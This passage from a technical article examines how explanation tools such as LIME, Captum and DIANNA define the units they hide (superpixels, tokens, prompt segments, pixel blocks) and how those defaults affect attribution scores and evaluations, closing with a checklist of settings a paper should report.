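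Xplique also uses scikit-image's quickshift by default. In the R version of LIME, the user instead sets the number of superpixels and the weight of position relative to colour, according to the code for *plot image*.

The number of masks and their weights also vary. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the original LIME code, raises the default number of masks from 1,000 to 5,000 and the kernel width from 0.25 to 25. The kernel width controls how quickly a mask's weight falls as the mask hides more of the image, and is unrelated to quickshift's kernel size. In the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui give, the intact image has a weight of 1, and a mask that hides half the segments has a weight of about 0.50 with LIME's default width and more than 0.999 with DIANNA's. DIANNA's masks therefore all have practically equal weight, so the surrogate is no longer local.

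Both of DIANNA's values match LIME's defaults for text and may come from them. LIME's text code multiplies distances by 100 before applying the kernel, so a width of 25 has the same effect there as 0.25 has for images.

For text, LIME splits the input at every run of characters that aren't letters, digits or underscores. "Well-made" becomes two units, and "don't" becomes "don" and "t". Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so everything between two punctuation marks becomes a single unit.

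By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single score. The documentation recommends changing this setting if the classifier uses word order, which transformers do. After the change, each occurrence gets its own score, and LIME replaces hidden words with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. A subword tokenizer will probably split "UNKWORDZ" into several meaningless tokens, so a replacement from the model's vocabulary is better.

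Other libraries change the unit. ferret gives LIME the model's token IDs, separated by spaces, so LIME treats each token as a word. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* replaces LIME's splitting rule with a tokenizer. The scores in a paper that used LIME for text may therefore be for distinct words, word positions or tokens.

### Units that the user defines

Captum is Meta's open-source explanation library for PyTorch. For images, a user can supply a feature mask, an array of the same shape as the input that assigns each pixel to a numbered group. Without one, Captum treats each colour value of each pixel as a separate feature. A 224-by-224 photograph then has 150,528 features, too many for a perturbation method.

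*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes a similar approach to prompts. Its example prompt begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", and the model has to continue with Dave's personal interests. Hiding the token "Palm" leaves "Coast, FL", which is not a plausible city in Florida, so the model's output may change because of the strange name rather than the missing information.

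Captum therefore lets users write the prompt as a template with gaps. In the example, the gaps hold the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Each value has a replacement, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast" and "doctor" for "lawyer". The rest of the prompt never changes and gets no score.

Even when the city is defined as one unit, the prompt can become implausible. Captum's simplest method replaces one unit at a time, which produces "Seattle, FL" and "Palm Coast, WA". Miglani and colleagues point out that the city and state are closely related, as are the name and pronoun, and that users can group each pair into a single unit.

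The replacement also affects what the score means. With "Seattle" as the baseline, the score for "Palm Coast" measures the effect of living there instead of in Seattle. Captum can draw replacements from a list, so the score depends less on any one city.

Gradient methods in Captum offer less choice because they score each token. Anyone who wants scores for the city or the occupation has to combine the token scores afterwards.

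### Retrieved passages and examples in a prompt

When a language model answers from supplied documents, researchers usually score sentences or whole documents. ContextCite, one of the methods tested in *Tokengeist*, hides sentences. These units suit a reader who wants to know which source to check, and scoring them takes far fewer model runs than scoring tokens.

Miglani and colleagues use equally large units for a prompt with four example film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and a fifth, clearly positive review for the model to label. They treat each example as one unit and compute Shapley values against a baseline prompt with no examples.

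All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive". The largest effect, −0.28, came from a positive review that praised "an amazing story". This is surprising, but the scores can't explain it because each unit contains a review, a label and some formatting, any of which could be responsible. Scoring the review and the label separately would take eight units instead of four, which is still few enough to run all 256 masks.

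Whole documents have a similar drawback, since a document's score doesn't show which of its statements mattered. Retrieval software also tends to split documents into fixed-length passages before anyone asks a question. If a split falls in the middle of an answer, the two passages will share the attribution in a way that depends on the indexing software.

### Blocks and steps in evaluation papers

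Papers that test explanations have their own conventions. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) hides blocks of 4 by 4 pixels for CIFAR and 32 by 32 pixels for ImageNet. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide and contains 64 blocks, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size of 224 pixels contains 49, so each block covers a similar share of the image in both datasets.

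One of the ImageNet models was ViT-B/32, whose patches are the same size as these blocks, so hiding a block hides one whole patch. With 14-pixel patches, the edges of a 32-pixel block would often cut through patches and leave them partly hidden.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues propose judging an explanation by its test score minus the score of the same explanation with its ranking reversed. They tested how well this difference preserved the original order of 10,000 random explanations. Compared with subtracting the score of a single random explanation, their method improved the rank correlation on ImageNet by 0.108 to 0.150 with blocks, depending on the network, but only by 0.016 to 0.040 with single pixels. On CIFAR, the improvement was 0.054 in both cases.

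Eiras-Franco and colleagues link the larger gain on ImageNet to the higher quality of superpixel explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment, which used random explanations at both levels. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only the pixel results would think much less of the method.

Some papers and tools fill hidden blocks with zeros, which can mean two different colours. Before an image is normalised, zero is black. After the normalisation that many ImageNet networks use, zero is the average colour of the training images, and Pihlgren and Främling use it in this sense. "Zero baseline" therefore identifies the fill colour only if the paper also says whether the zeros were applied before or after normalisation.

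Pihlgren and Främling hide pixels rather than blocks, in order of score, and run the network at ten levels, from nothing hidden to everything hidden. Each step hides a ninth of the image, or about 5,600 pixels. That is more than five cells of the 7×7 grid, so the test can't show whether an explanation ranked those five cells correctly among themselves. They hide tied pixels in a fixed but arbitrary order.

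### Where the defaults came from

LIME's superpixels come from work on photographs, where neighbouring pixels of similar colour often belong to the same object. That rationale doesn't justify dividing flat areas, as quickshift does, because they contain nothing to separate. It also fails for scanned documents, as the comparison with text boxes showed.

Using a small number of units, such as RISE's 49 cells, reduces computation. That is a weaker reason to use few units when the model is small enough to run many thousands of times, or when a reader needs to find something much smaller than a cell. A default number of masks also doesn't ensure stable scores. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients stabilise if the number of masks is large enough, but the number their guarantee requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies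 it by at least 128. They acknowledge that the guarantee is poor for large numbers of superpixels. Far fewer masks may be enough in practice, so only repeated runs can show whether 1,000 are.

Tokens and patches are convenient because the model already uses them, and hiding one leaves the others intact. They work well for studying how one model processes its input, but less well for comparing two models. For example, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 would give 49 and 196 scores for the same photograph, and two language models may split the same sentence differently.

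### What a paper should report

Because defaults differ between tools and can change between versions, "we used the default settings" isn't enough to reproduce an explanation. A paper should give:

- **Segmentation:** the algorithm, its settings, the software version and any random seed, together with the size of the image at that point. For text, this means the splitting rule or tokenizer.
- **Number of units:** the average and range that the algorithm actually produced.
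- **Baseline:** the fill or replacement text, and whether a fill colour applies before or after normalisation.
- **Query budget:** the number of masks, how the method draws and weights them, and how many times the researchers repeated each explanation.
- **Pooling rule:** how scores for pixels, tokens or segments become scores for anything larger.
- **Test units:** what the test hides at each step, how it orders ties, and whether the curve counts units or area.

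Telnoff and colleagues argue that segmentation is part of the explanation method, so their study of scanned documents is a reasonable one to check against this list.

| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Algorithms, grid sizes, text-recognition software | Settings for Quickshift and SLIC, image size |
| Number of units | A plot with one point per image | Average for each segmentation |
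| Baseline | Black | |
| Query budget | 100 to 8,000 masks, with the weighting formula | Number of masks behind the main results, number of repeated runs |
| Pooling rule | None needed for the segment scores | How they ranked a code that covered several segments |
| Test units | Each segmentation's own regions | Whether the curves count regions or area |

The paper does give the classifier's learning rate, batch size and best training epoch, so it documents the model more fully than the superpixels.

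Some of the gaps affect the conclusions. Quickshift's explanations were less consistent than those from text boxes with a 30×10 grid, which can have more than 300 segments. Since consistency generally fell as the number of segments rose, Quickshift may have produced even more segments than that. But with LIME's default settings, it would produce only about 80 segments on a blank page of 224 by 224 pixels. Either the pages were larger, the settings were different, or something other than the number of segments made Quickshift inconsistent. Knowing the settings and segment counts would help to determine which.

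The low average rank of the identification codes under SLIC is hard to interpret without the pooling rule. If three segments contain parts of a code and rank 4th, 40th and 70th, the code ranks 4th by its best segment and 38th by the average. An engineer looking at the top five segments would find the code, even though its average rank is well outside the top five.

Pihlgren and Främling come closer to a complete report. They give the number of SLIC centres, the smoothing width, the fills, the budgets and the steps of the test, but they describe the remaining SLIC settings only as scikit-image's defaults. Researchers can avoid this dependence on software versions by publishing the segment maps, which are just arrays with one whole number per pixel.
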